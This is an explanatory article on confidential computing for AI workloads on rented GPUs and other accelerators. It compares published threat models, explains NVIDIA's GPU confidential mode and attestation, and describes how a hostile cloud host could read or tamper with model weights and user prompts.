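# Confidential AI computing on cloud accelerators: threat models for tenants who do not trust the host, other tenants or the hardware around the chip

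## What a cloud tenant hands over when renting an accelerator

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques for running a program on somebody else's computer while keeping the computer's owner from reading or changing the program's data. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but data must normally be decrypted in memory before a processor can compute on it. Whoever controls the machine can then read or change the decrypted data.

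Large AI models make the problem more serious because they run on accelerators, which are processors built for AI work. These are most often graphics processing units (GPUs), but they also include neural processing units (NPUs), tensor processing units (TPUs) and reprogrammable chips called FPGAs. Many organisations rent servers with accelerators attached from a cloud provider. The provider still owns the hardware, its technicians can open the case, and its software runs underneath everything the customer, or tenant, installs. That software and its administrators make up the host. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, use "heterogeneous" for computing that combines several types of processor, and a cloud of such servers is a heterogeneous cloud.

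### A 70-billion-parameter model on two rented chips

Suppose a company has trained a language model with 70 billion parameters and wants to sell its answers without letting anyone copy the model. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers produced by training, and a thief who has them has most of what is needed to run the model. At 2 bytes each, they take up 140 GB. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, according to the hardware table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so the company rents two to hold the model.

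Two cards leave only 20 GB for everything else. Much of that goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text to produce the next one. *More GPUs or a Smaller Cache?* (2026) tested Llama-2-70B, an open model of about this size, split across two GPUs with 72 GB usable on each. The cache was 99 to 100 percent full with roughly 13 requests in progress.

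The number of chips needed depends on how much memory each one has. A single NVIDIA B200, a newer chip with 192 GB, could hold all the weights. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) uses the Huawei Ascend 910A, an NPU with 32 GB, and the company would need at least five of those. The number of chips affects security as well as cost, because chips that share a model have to exchange data over links that a single chip would not use.

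### From the tenant's disk to the answer

Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, describe a rental without confidential computing in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The prompt, the answer, the cache and the weights are all plaintext in server memory and on the links between chips. With enough privilege, the hypervisor, the host operating system, another tenant or someone with physical access could read them. How each could reach the data depends on where it is.

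The weights start as files on the company's own disk. The company encrypts them and uploads them to the provider's storage, where administrators can delete or corrupt the files but need the key to read them. Leaving the key in the provider's key management service is convenient, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns that an attacker who takes over the company's cloud administrator account can grant himself decryption rights with a simple policy edit. A key server on the company's own machine blocks this attack, though the company then has to build and secure that server.

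On the rented server, the company's code runs in a virtual machine (VM), a computer created in software with its own operating system. The host's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among several VMs, assigns memory to each VM. Once the company's VM obtains the key and decrypts the weights into server memory, the hypervisor can read or rewrite them. The tenant's own software cannot prevent this because, as Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) stress in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, defences inside an application cannot restrict a program that runs beneath it.

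A user's prompt crosses the internet under TLS, the encryption that web browsers use. In the safer setup, only the company's VM can decrypt it. Some services instead decrypt it at the provider's front end and forward the plain text, which gives the provider access sooner. In either case, the decrypted prompt ends up in the same memory as the weights, where anyone who can read the weights can also read the prompt.

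Besides the hypervisor, servers usually have another way in through the baseboard management controller, a small second computer for remote maintenance. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, NVIDIA's own white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a technician who logs in to this controller as having full access to everything in the server.

Next the weights have to reach the accelerators, which connect to the processor over PCIe, the standard link for add-on cards. Software sends commands through memory-mapped registers. The card's control registers and memory appear to the processor as ordinary memory addresses, and software operates the card by writing to them. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) traces the path of such a write. The processor recognises that the address belongs to a device. The root complex,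 the hub where PCIe joins the processor, then puts the write in a packet and forwards it to the right card, using routing tables that the server's firmware fills in at boot. Bulk data mostly travels by direct memory access (DMA), in which the card reads or writes server memory without the processor copying the data.

Loading a model uses both register writes and direct memory access (DMA). *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes the sequence on an NVIDIA GPU. The tenant's software writes a group of commands into a buffer in server memory, for instance to copy a block of weights, and then writes a pointer to the group into a register on the card. The card's command processor fetches the commands, and a copy engine moves the data by DMA. To start a calculation, the software sends another group of commands containing the address of the program to run (a "kernel") and its parameters.

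A hostile host can interfere at each of these steps. It can read or alter the weights and the prompt in the DMA buffer. It can also change the kernel's address so the GPU runs a different program on the company's data. Someone with physical access to the machine can record the traffic with a PCIe analyser, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as common equipment for debugging new chips.

The IOMMU (input/output memory management unit) restricts DMA by translating the addresses in a device's requests and blocking any that fall outside the memory assigned to that device. In the example, it stops the company's GPUs from accessing other tenants' memory and protects the company's memory from other tenants' cards. But in a plain rental the hypervisor fills in the IOMMU's tables, so the IOMMU doesn't protect the company from the hypervisor.

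The weights are stored in the accelerators' own memory, about 70 GB on each card, along with the cache. On the H100 this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. The data is in plaintext while the accelerator computes on it. In a plain rental, the host can read this memory through its memory-mapped addresses or map the tenant's pages into a command channel that the host controls. Volos and colleagues judge it extremely difficult for a physical attacker to open a GPU package and tap the connections inside. Another tenant normally cannot access a card that the provider has assigned whole to one VM, but data can be exposed if tenants share a card or if one receives a card that nobody wiped.

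Each card holds half the model, so the two exchange partial results at every layer. NVIDIA's larger servers carry these over NVLink, a fast link between GPUs that does not pass through the processor. The partial results are derived from the user's prompt and travel unencrypted in a plain rental. The answer returns one token at a time, by DMA to server memory, then into the VM, and then to the user over TLS. Everyone who could read the prompt can also read the answer. An attacker with write access to memory along the way could change the answer or the model's weights, probably without the user ever noticing.

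### What a confidential VM protects

Processor makers have closed part of this route. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, should be unable to read or change. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire VM, which is then called a confidential VM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential VM gets its own temporary key, and an engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data written to the VM's private memory and decrypts it when it is read back. The hypervisor can still switch the VM off, but it can no longer read the weights.

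The host starts the VM and could secretly start an ordinary one instead of a confidential one, so the tenant needs attestation to tell which is running. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs that fingerprint with a key whose certificate traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

In the example, the company holds back the key to its weights until it has checked this evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the exchange step by step:

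1. The confidential VM opens an encrypted connection to the company's key server.
2. It sends a signed attestation document that contains a public key made for the occasion.
3. The key server verifies the document, encrypts the weight key with that public key, and returns it.

Only the VM that produced the document can open the reply. A user can run a similar check before sending a prompt. The evidence covers the chip and its software but doesn't cover the room where the machine is kept.

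The trusted computing base (TCB) consists of every part that must behave correctly for the security promise to hold. Here, that means the processor, its firmware, and the whole operating system inside the VM. The main gain is that the TCB excludes the hypervisor. Dhar and colleagues still think it is too large, because an entire guest operating system is a lot of code to trust.

### Why accelerators were a gap

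A confidential VM also blocks devices from its private memory, because the host chooses which devices to attach. Data for a device goes through a staging buffer in ordinary shared memory outside the encrypted area (NVIDIA's documents call it a bounce buffer). The VM encrypts the data and copies the ciphertext into the buffer, and the device reads it by DMA. This works well for a disk or a network card, because neither needs to decrypt the data it stores or forwards.

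An ordinary accelerator sits outside the boundary that the processor protects, but it needs the weights and numbers derived from the prompt in plaintext to multiply them. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but Forough and colleagues put their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which is too much for a chat service on a model this size. A tenant with a confidential VM and an ordinary GPU therefore had to either run the model slowly on the processor, where it was protected, or send the weights to the GPU and lose that protection when they crossed the PCIe connection.

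Volos and colleagues also argued against copying the processor makers' remedy of encrypting memory and checking its integrity, because this would use up capacity and bandwidth, both already scarce on accelerators. They preferred to trust the memory inside the package and control access to it. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, works on the same principle. Published accounts of the next generation, Blackwell, conflict. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights in HBM as plaintext behind access control on both generations, while *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell encrypts HBM, though it dates from when no cloud yet offered Blackwell's B100 in confidential mode.

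### Who wants what kept from whom

The company in the example is both the tenant and the model owner. Its users are data owners, and their secrets are the prompts and answers. The cloud provider is the third party. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that none of the three should have to trust the others. The roles are less distinct in real deployments. Dhar and colleagues note that a cloud provider may serve its own model, and that one model may have two owners, one who trained the original and one who adapted it.

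Protection from the host gives the company most of what it wants, but it gives the user less, because the company's own code decrypts the prompt and could keep a copy. The user therefore also needs evidence about that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties audit the source and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the program and confirm that the result matches what the machine runs. Because the published program must not contain the company's secrets, the weights arrive separately and encrypted.

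Some model weights need protection for reasons beyond trade secrecy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that defines five security levels for model weights. For the top two, which cover models with dangerous capabilities and state-backed thieves, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available. At those levels, the owner may also want to block its own access to the weights.

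The provider wants to be able to show that it cannot see tenants' data, but it also has to run the data centre. It must update firmware, replace cards, and stop one tenant from crashing the host or leaving a GPU unusable for the next. This work requires the kind of privileged access that tenants want removed.

The TCB also has to include the chip maker. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each GPU during manufacture and signs the firmware that runs on it, most of which is closed. Gu and colleagues had to work out how the confidential mode operates from patents, a white paper and the messages they observed between the drivers and the card. A chip maker has commercial reasons to keep its design private, but tenants have to trust that design with their secrets without being able to inspect it.

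### From research designs to a product

In 2018, trusted execution environments (TEEs) covered the CPU but not the devices attached to it. Graviton, a design by Volos and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon, put one inside the GPU. The driver, the software that manages the card, ordinarily has complete control of the card's memory. Graviton's main change was to make the driver route each allocation through the GPU's command processor, which records who owns which memory and blocks access by anyone else. The researchers had no such chip, so they emulated the new features on existing NVIDIA cards and measured overheads of 17 to 33 percent, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic.

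A year later, Jang and colleagues took the opposite approach with HIX, which leaves the GPU unchanged and modifies the system around it. HIX moves the driver's key functions from the operating system into an SGX enclave, lets only that enclave access the card's registers, and freezes the root complex's routing once the enclave is running. The approach could extend to other PCIe accelerators, and its performance overhead averaged 26 percent in an emulated system. But because the card has no new encryption hardware, HIX's threat model excludes the physical attacks on the PCIe link that Volos and colleagues had set out to resist.

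Both designs needed hardware changes that only chip makers could put into production. Microsoft Research says Graviton was one of two papers behind the vision it later pursued with NVIDIA. According to Microsoft, an early result was a preview of confidential GPU machines based on NVIDIA's Ampere generation.

The H100 followed with GPU Confidential Computing (GPU-CC), a mode that encrypts traffic to and from the card and blocks the host from accessing the card's protected memory. Gu and colleagues call it the first commercial solution of its kind. NVIDIA released it as a private preview in July 2023, and the revision history of NVIDIA's white paper dates general availability to February 2024. Microsoft's Azure was the first cloud to offer it, according to Su's announcement for NVIDIA, *Now in General Availability*. GPU-CC still needs a confidential VM on the processor side, and Wang and Oswald's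 survey found that most research designs also depend on a processor TEE to protect the driver. The tenant's TCB therefore includes the GPU and its firmware in addition to everything it already contained.

That first general release covered one GPU per VM, so it could not serve the 140 GB model. Hopper's multi-GPU mode can, but Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that it assigns all eight GPUs in a server to a single confidential VM and leaves NVLink traffic between them unencrypted. The company would have to take eight GPUs to use two, and partial results would pass between those two unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts NVLink and lets a confidential VM have up to eight GPUs.

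Confidential computing also slows workloads less than it used to. On a server with eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference (running a finished model) and 10 to 13 percent for training. Unsuitable software settings raised the inference loss to between 30 and 40 percent. They measured only the slowdown and assumed that the protection was secure. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs for its Vera Rubin NVL72 system.

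## What a threat model states, and how published ones differ

The company from the earlier example can now rent a confidential VM with a GPU in confidential mode. Whether its weights are safe there depends on who wants them and what that person can do to the machine. Designers set out these conditions in a threat model, which has four parts: the assets to protect and the security goals for each, the abilities they assume the attacker has, the parts of the system they trust, and the attacks they exclude.

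The assets in a threat model include more than the model's weights. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 designs for accelerator TEEs and divides the assets into the workload and the accelerator's environment. The workload includes inputs, outputs, model parameters, program code and the page tables that record where data sits in memory. The environment includes hardware state, such as the contents of control registers. An attacker who can change the right register may be able to point the chip at different data without accessing the weights.

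*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sets three typical security goals for its system, which places a security controller between an ordinary accelerator and the PCIe bus. Confidentiality means that an attacker cannot read the data, integrity means that nobody can change it unnoticed, and isolation means that other software and devices are kept away from the task while it runs.

Encryption alone can keep data confidential without protecting its integrity. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, someone who cannot read encrypted traffic can still alter it and introduce errors that nobody notices. NVIDIA's GPUs therefore attach an authentication tag to each message. The receiver recomputes the tag with the shared key, and decryption fails if the two tags differ.

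A threat model is most useful when it lists the actions an attacker can take, because a label such as "malicious administrator" is too vague. In Gu and colleagues' list for GPU-CC, the attacker can control the boot firmware, the hypervisor and the host operating system, and can read and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU. The attacker can also overwrite the GPU's firmware, move the GPU from one confidential VM to another, or pull it out of its slot.

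A threat model trusts components and excludes methods of attack, and the two are easy to confuse. Gu and colleagues trust the inside of the GPU package and exclude decapsulation, which means cutting the package open to probe the connections inside. They consider this difficult and likely to ruin the chip. If somebody found a cheap and reliable way to do it, neither the exclusion nor the trust that rests on it would still be reasonable.

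Calling a system "secure" has no definite meaning until all four parts of the threat model are specified. For example, the H100's HBM holds plaintext on separate memory chips inside the processor's package. Gu and colleagues draw the boundary at the package, so their model permits this. Xuan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, trust only the deep neural network (DNN) accelerator itself and distrust all off-chip memory. Read literally, their model puts HBM outside the boundary, so the H100 fails. The two groups make different assumptions about what an attacker can reach, so testing the card could not settle the disagreement.

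### Three meanings of an untrusted environment

Designers often say they do not trust the environment around the accelerator. They may mean the software that drives it, the wires and devices around it, or the chip and its maker.

Almost every design treats the hypervisor, the host operating system and any driver that runs under them as hostile. HIX (Jang et al., 2019) goes little further, since it excludes physical attacks on PCIe. Designs differ in how they handle the driver. A GPU's driver and its supporting libraries control what the chip does next, so some designs move them into a TEE on the processor and trust them there. Of the 51 designs that Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed, 42 rely on a processor TEE, but only 23 of those use it to protect the driver. The other 19 protect the workload and leave the driver outside, which can work because a driver can allocate memory for a task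 without reading what the memory holds.

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) presents ITX, a set of security extensions for Graphcore's AI chip, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). ITX can work with a processor that has no TEE because the IPU's compiler fixes every calculation and data transfer in advance, leaving the host's software few decisions to corrupt.

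A tenant who distrusts the hardware around the chip distrusts the PCIe link, its switches, neighbouring cards and, in some models, memory outside the chip. The threat model then includes attackers with physical access. Access control can be enough against hostile software, because the hardware can refuse a program's request. Probing a wire bypasses those checks, so the design has to encrypt and authenticate the signals and detect replayed messages. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that many designs lack memory encryption and so cannot defend against physical threats.

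One reason may be that protecting data outside the chip slows the accelerator. In Xuan and colleagues' model, every block of data that leaves the chip needs encryption, an authentication tag and a version number that counts how often the chip has written to that address. The version number lets the chip recognise an old copy. The tags travel over the same memory connection as the data, and that connection often limits an accelerator's speed. Xuan and colleagues developed a scheduling method, Seculor, that avoids authenticating the same data twice. It cut the memory traffic for security data by 91.2 percent and improved performance by an average of 50.2 percent over earlier secure designs. Gains of that size suggest that distrusting memory had slowed the earlier designs considerably.

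Very few designers distrust the chip and its maker. The chip computes on plaintext and signs the attestation evidence, so a malicious chip could copy the weights and then sign a report showing nothing wrong. Wang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have to trust the hardware vendor, since they assume the accelerator's firmware contains no malicious code.

ITX has a much stronger threat model than most. Vaswani and colleagues assume that attackers control manufacturing and assembly after tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, including the step that loads firmware and secrets into each device. The tenant still has to trust the chip's designers.

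### Five published models compared

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a chapter in its guide for people who deploy its hardware (last updated on 1 June 2026), instead sets out what each party to a deployment may control and what it must not obtain. For example, NVIDIA trusts the platform operator to keep the service available and launch the VM correctly, but the operator must not obtain unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory.

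| Model | What the attacker can do | What the designers trust | What they exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ccAI, by Wang and colleagues | Control the host operating system, hypervisor and drivers; read and alter PCIe traffic; try to tamper with the accelerator | The confidential VM; the accelerator's maker and firmware | Side channels; denial of service |
| GPU-CC, as described by Gu and colleagues | Control host software; read host memory; read and alter PCIe traffic; overwrite card firmware; move or remove cards | The confidential VM; the inside of the GPU package | Denial of service; opening the chip package |
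| Deployment guidance, by NVIDIA | Use privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre through normal platform controls | The VM's software; the administrators who release keys; the operator, for availability | Physical attack; side channels; denial of service |
| ITX, by Vaswani and colleagues | Control all host software; read and alter PCIe traffic; control manufacturing after tapeout | The chip's designers; the chip packages; in the prototype, the links between chips | Most side channels, including timing and power; physical probes on the IPU |
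| Secure DNN accelerator, by Xuan and colleagues | Read or change anything outside the accelerator, by software or physical means | The accelerator | Power and electromagnetic side channels; inputs crafted to fool the model |

A threat model can assume a powerful attacker yet cover only part of a deployment. Xuan and colleagues assume the attacker controls everything outside the chip, but their stated focus is memory during a calculation, so a tenant would need other mechanisms for the driver and for attestation. NVIDIA's guidance assumes a much weaker attacker but covers far more of a real deployment. It states, for example, that if the application logs customers' prompts, the logs are not protected.

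Some entries matter more for large models than for small ones. The ITX prototype does not encrypt the links between IPUs, so Vaswani and colleagues have to trust them, and they acknowledge that this leaves the prototype open to physical attack. They expect a later generation to add encryption. An IPU has roughly 900 MB of on-chip memory, so a small model might fit on one or two. The company's 140 GB model would need more than 150 to stay entirely on-chip, and partial results would constantly cross the unprotected links.

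Side channels, which reveal information through effects of a computation such as its running time or power draw, are a weak point for everybody. ITX deals with one kind, a program's memory access pattern. Each task has an IPU to itself, and the on-chip memory always responds in the same time, so a neighbouring program has nothing to measure. Vaswani and colleagues also aim to resist glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's power supply or clock to cause errors.

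Gu and colleagues found a timing side channel in GPU-CC's transfers between the driver and the processor that manages the GPU. They intercepted 4,394 of these transfers during the life of one VM and measured how long different sizes took. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took substantially longer. The host could therefore learn something about a transfer's size, though not its contents. Gu and colleagues recommend making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

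### Does GPU-CC cover physical attack?

Two rows of the table seem to contradict each other. Gu and colleagues include snooping and tampering on PCIe in the threat model for GPU-CC, while NVIDIA's deployment guidance lists physical attacks and side channels among the threats that confidential computing does not protect against.

NVIDIA's own white papers support the researchers' account of what the product promises. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) places "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated" ones out of scope. The 2025 revision (Nertney and Mandakolathur) keeps the same lists. Both versions define "basic" only through one example. An interposer, a small circuit that an attacker inserts into a bus to watch or alter signals, should not be able to leak data or code from PCIe or from DDR, the server's ordinary memory.

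The documents probably differ because the white papers set goals for a GPU, while the deployment guidance deals with whole servers. The GPU can meet the goal on PCIe by itself, because its own engines encrypt and authenticate the traffic. It does not control the encryption of DDR memory, which the server's processor handles, and the processor makers exclude physical attacks on the memory bus. In October 2025, two months after the latest white paper, Intel (2025) reaffirmed this exclusion, and AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Because the weights pass through DDR memory on their way to the GPU, NVIDIA's newer and narrower statement is more accurate for a whole server.

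"Side channel" also means different things in the two sets of documents. In the white papers, the term covers the baseboard management controller and a debugging port called JTAG. In confidential mode, the GPU disables JTAG and limits the management controller to basic health information. It also turns off the performance counters, which could reveal how a program behaves. Researchers mostly use the term for leaks through timing, power and similar signals. NVIDIA can therefore close the management routes, as the white papers describe, without addressing the leaks that researchers call side channels.

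NVIDIA also wrote the guidance for a different reader, the model vendor whose weights will run in environments that its business customers control. Those customers should not see the weights but may have physical access to the servers, so excluding physical attack is more serious than it would be in a large public cloud with guards and vetted technicians.

A tenant may infer from the white papers and from Gu and colleagues that NVIDIA designed the H100 so that someone recording its PCIe traffic gets ciphertext. The evidence that this works is less complete. Gu and colleagues traced six routes between the confidential VM and the GPU. The one that carries weights and prompts runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Important parts of CUDA are closed source, so they could only reason about what the protection on that route should look like, and they marked the route's confidentiality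 and integrity as unknown.

The tenant also cannot assume that every link has the same protection. In 2023 Nertney named PCIe and NVLink as connections that an attacker might tap, but the 2025 revision of the passage mentions only PCIe. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted NVLink traffic in Hopper's multi-GPU mode, although the equipment to decode it may be hard to obtain.

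A tenant may infer from the deployment guidance that NVIDIA makes no promise about physical attacks on a deployed system. NVIDIA may reasonably treat a successful probe attack as out of scope rather than as a defect to fix. This does not mean that PCIe encryption is missing or broken, but a cautious tenant should rely only on what the guidance promises and treat the encryption as an extra obstacle to an attacker. If probe attacks are a serious concern, the choice of operator and building matters as much as the choice of chip.

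### Why designers exclude denial of service

None of the five models guarantees that a tenant's work will finish. Three explicitly exclude denial of service, and the other two guarantee only confidentiality and integrity.

Threat models for confidential computing can hardly cover denial of service by the provider, because the provider controls the electricity. According to NVIDIA's guidance, the platform operator can power off the machine, block the network or refuse to launch the VM, and encryption can't prevent any of this. The provider also needs these powers to cut off customers who don't pay and to shut down a VM that is attacking somebody else.

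Bertani's *Confidential Computing* compares four processor TEEs, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM. Denial of service by the host against a tenant's VM is out of scope for all four, but the Intel, AMD and IBM versions protect the hypervisor from denial of service by a tenant.

A plain power cut does little to endanger the secrecy of the weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the keys for the VM's and the GPU's memory sit in slots that the hypervisor cannot access, and that the hardware destroys the keys when the VM shuts down or the GPU resets. According to Nertney, a reset also locks the GPU's memory until the firmware has wiped it. The company loses time and perhaps revenue, but it can see that the service has stopped and can complain, claim compensation or move to another provider.

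### When an interruption does more than stop the work

That argument depends on the interruption stopping everything and on somebody noticing. But a hostile host can drop one command, delay one step or restart a job at a moment it chooses, while everything else appears to run normally.

Suppose the company loads its model and then sends a second set of weights to correct a dangerous fault. If the design doesn't check that every command arrived, a host can drop the second transfer and leave users with a model that still answers but has the old fault. Wang, Huang and colleagues list such interference among the attacks on accelerator software, and say a host may shuffle, repeat or drop tasks, or end them early. These attacks violate integrity because they change the result, even though the attacker can only interrupt the work.

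ccAI treats them that way. It checks the order of PCIe packets, so that it can detect when somebody has deleted, repeated or rearranged them. The host can still stop the task, but it should not be able to change the task quietly.

GPU-CC appears to be less complete here. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands sent by the driver to the GPU's management processor through shared memory were encrypted, but the pointers showing which command to read or write next were in plaintext. The host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or omit commands, which they judge may partly undermine integrity. They also found that the signal reporting a finished memory wipe was unprotected. A false signal could, in principle, lead the driver to reuse memory that still holds a tenant's data. They reported these findings to NVIDIA and recommend protecting the pointers and signals as well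 as the contents.

Interruptions can also reveal data. The host still schedules the processor, so it decides when a confidential VM runs and pauses. Gu and colleagues cite published attacks on AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs that exploit this control. Some send malicious interrupts, while others use single-stepping, which pauses the VM after each instruction and gives the attacker a chance to measure that instruction's effects.

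The tenant's own software can make selective interruption worse. Before the tenant uses a GPU, its attestation software queries an NVIDIA service to check whether any of the card's certificates have been revoked. If the software accepts the card when it gets no reply, a host can get a revoked card accepted by blocking that one request. Training jobs have a similar weakness. The host can stop the VM and supply an older saved copy of the model when the VM restarts. The counters that protect PCIe traffic against replay don't prevent this, because the shutdown destroyed the keys they belonged to. The tenant has to record which copy is the latest somewhere the host cannot rewrite.

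A threat model can therefore exclude denial of service if an interruption can only stop the work and the tenant's software treats every missing reply as a failure. It still has to cover dropped commands, repeated commands and carefully timed pauses. A tenant comparing designs should check whether the designers count these as attacks on integrity and confidentiality or exclude them as denial of service. If an outage would be dangerous, as it might be for a hospital that relies on the AI model, the tenant also needs a second provider.

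## An untrusted host: the provider's software and administrators

A hostile host can attack an ordinary accelerator without special equipment, because running a server already requires most of the access an attacker would want. If the company from the earlier example keeps its confidential VM but leaves its two GPUs in normal mode, about 70 GB of weights sits in plaintext on each card, outside the memory that the processor encrypts.

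The host can read the card's memory through windows of memory-mapped addresses, which the card's base address registers (BARs) define. In normal mode, as Gu and colleagues explain, the host's administrators can freely read and change the registers and memory behind these windows. A program on the host could copy the weights while the model continued to answer users, and nothing inside the confidential VM would show the copying.

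The host can also change where the GPU finds its data. Programs on a GPU use virtual addresses, and page tables translate these into physical locations. The tables usually sit in the card's own memory, so a host that can write to that memory can edit them. The host could make a calculation use different weights or send the results to a page it can read, without altering the program or the original weights.

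Changing the GPU's firmware gives the host more lasting control. A GPU has start-up code, called the VBIOS, and several small processors that run their own firmware. If the card doesn't check signatures, the host can install a version that copies data or skips a security check, and reinstalling the software in the VM won't remove it. The host can make such changes remotely through the baseboard management controller. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used one of these controllers to rewrite the firmware of an AMD server, and Gu and colleagues list the controller among the ways to reach a GPU's settings.

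Finally, the host decides which VM gets which card. It can detach the company's GPU and attach it to a VM of its own, and if nobody wipes the memory first, the weights will still be there. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs have historically lacked the strict memory isolation of ordinary processors, which makes attacks on leftover data more effective.

### Starting from signed firmware

NVIDIA designed GPU-CC to block all of these attacks, starting with the firmware. The card stores its mode setting in a small memory chip, and a change takes effect at the next reset. Because the host can change this setting, the tenant has to check the GPU's signed attestation report before sending anything secret.

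After the reset, the GPU's internal processors start one after another. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence on an H100:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from code fixed in the chip, which authenticates the FSP's firmware. Some servers have a separate security chip that also checks it.
2. The driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, places firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) in unprotected server memory. It sends the FSP the address together with hashes, public keys and signatures.
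3. The FSP copies the first part of this firmware, verifies the signature and runs it.
4. That first part copies the main firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts the GSP.

The host can read the firmware in unprotected memory. It can also corrupt the firmware, but then the signature check fails and the GSP doesn't start. The GPU makes its own copy before checking the signature and checks that copy, so the host can't swap in another version between the check and when the code runs.

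A valid signature proves that NVIDIA released the firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws. An old release with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so the tenant also needs to know which version is running.

Nobody outside NVIDIA can observe the whole sequence, and the public accounts differ in details. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, the FSP sets up confidential mode and performs attestation. According to NVIDIA's patents, both jobs belong to SEC2, a security processor that also handles protected commands. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, because a tenant must trust both processors anyway.

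### Agreeing on keys through a hostile host

Once the GSP is running, it opens a session with the driver using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The exchange gives the driver and the GSP a shared master secret. The host carries the messages and can read them, but it cannot work out the secret from them.

The driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from this secret. Six protect traffic between the driver and the GSP, and six protect traffic to SEC2. The remaining 32 are for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the card. The H100 supports secure transfers on eight copy engines, and each of these has separate keys for the two directions and for kernel and user software.

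Each path has its own key, so if the host captures a message and sends it on a different path, the receiver checks it with a different key and authentication fails. Within a single path, counters should let the receiver detect old messages that the host sends again.

The keys last only as long as the driver's session. A driver normally shuts a GPU down when no program is using it, but in confidential mode this destroys the keys, according to an operations guide from NVIDIA (2025). The GPU then cannot open a new session until a reset has wiped it, so NVIDIA tells tenants to turn on "persistence mode", which keeps the driver loaded. The reset requirement also protects tenants, because a host that moves the company's GPU into its own VM must reset the card, erasing the weights, before its driver can open a session.

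### Closing the PCIe windows

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a compute protected region (CPR). The weights, the cache and the running programs belong there. A small part stays outside so the GPU can exchange data with other devices.

The GPU enforces the boundary around its protected memory region in both directions. A firewall on the PCIe side blocks the host from the region. A compute engine that has accessed the region can no longer access anything outside it, and any attempt causes a memory fault. Copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it on the way. The driver updates page tables through encrypted commands, so the host can no longer edit them through a window into GPU memory.

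Registers are harder to close off completely because the provider still needs some of them to manage the card. NVIDIA's BAR0 decoupler, named after the window that contains the control registers, hides most registers and leaves a limited set available.

Gu and colleagues measured how much confidential mode hides from the host on an H100. They wrote a program that simulates a hostile host by reading the whole 16 MB window 4 bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. They ran it with confidential mode off and then on.

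| Result of the read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With the mode off, roughly 333,000 fields returned values, so the firewall removed more than 99 percent of what the program could see. It also removed the error codes that had distinguished many fields from the rest. When almost everything returns zero, an attacker can't easily tell a hidden register from an address that has no register.

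The 1,042 remaining fields may be harmless, but outsiders cannot check because NVIDIA doesn't publish a description of its control registers. Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain what each field does and why the provider needs it. The scan also only read from the window, so it may have missed registers that return zero but accept writes. Write access matters more than read access to an attacker who wants to change the GPU's behaviour.

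### Moving data through staging buffers

With the windows closed, the company's weights reach the GPU through a staging buffer. The driver encrypts them inside the VM, and a copy engine on the GPU checks and decrypts each block while moving it into the protected region. Results return by the reverse process.

The extra copying and encryption take time. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200, a later Hopper GPU, and reported that using a confidential VM and GPU had a throughput overhead of 62.8 percent for one request at a time and 35.0 percent for batches of 64. Asad and Grunseid's loss was 1 to 3 percent on newer hardware with carefully chosen settings, so a tenant should measure its own workload before relying on either result.

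Some software also has to change. According to NVIDIA's guide, functions that register a program's existing memory for direct use by the GPU return an error in confidential mode. The firewall also blocks profiling tools.

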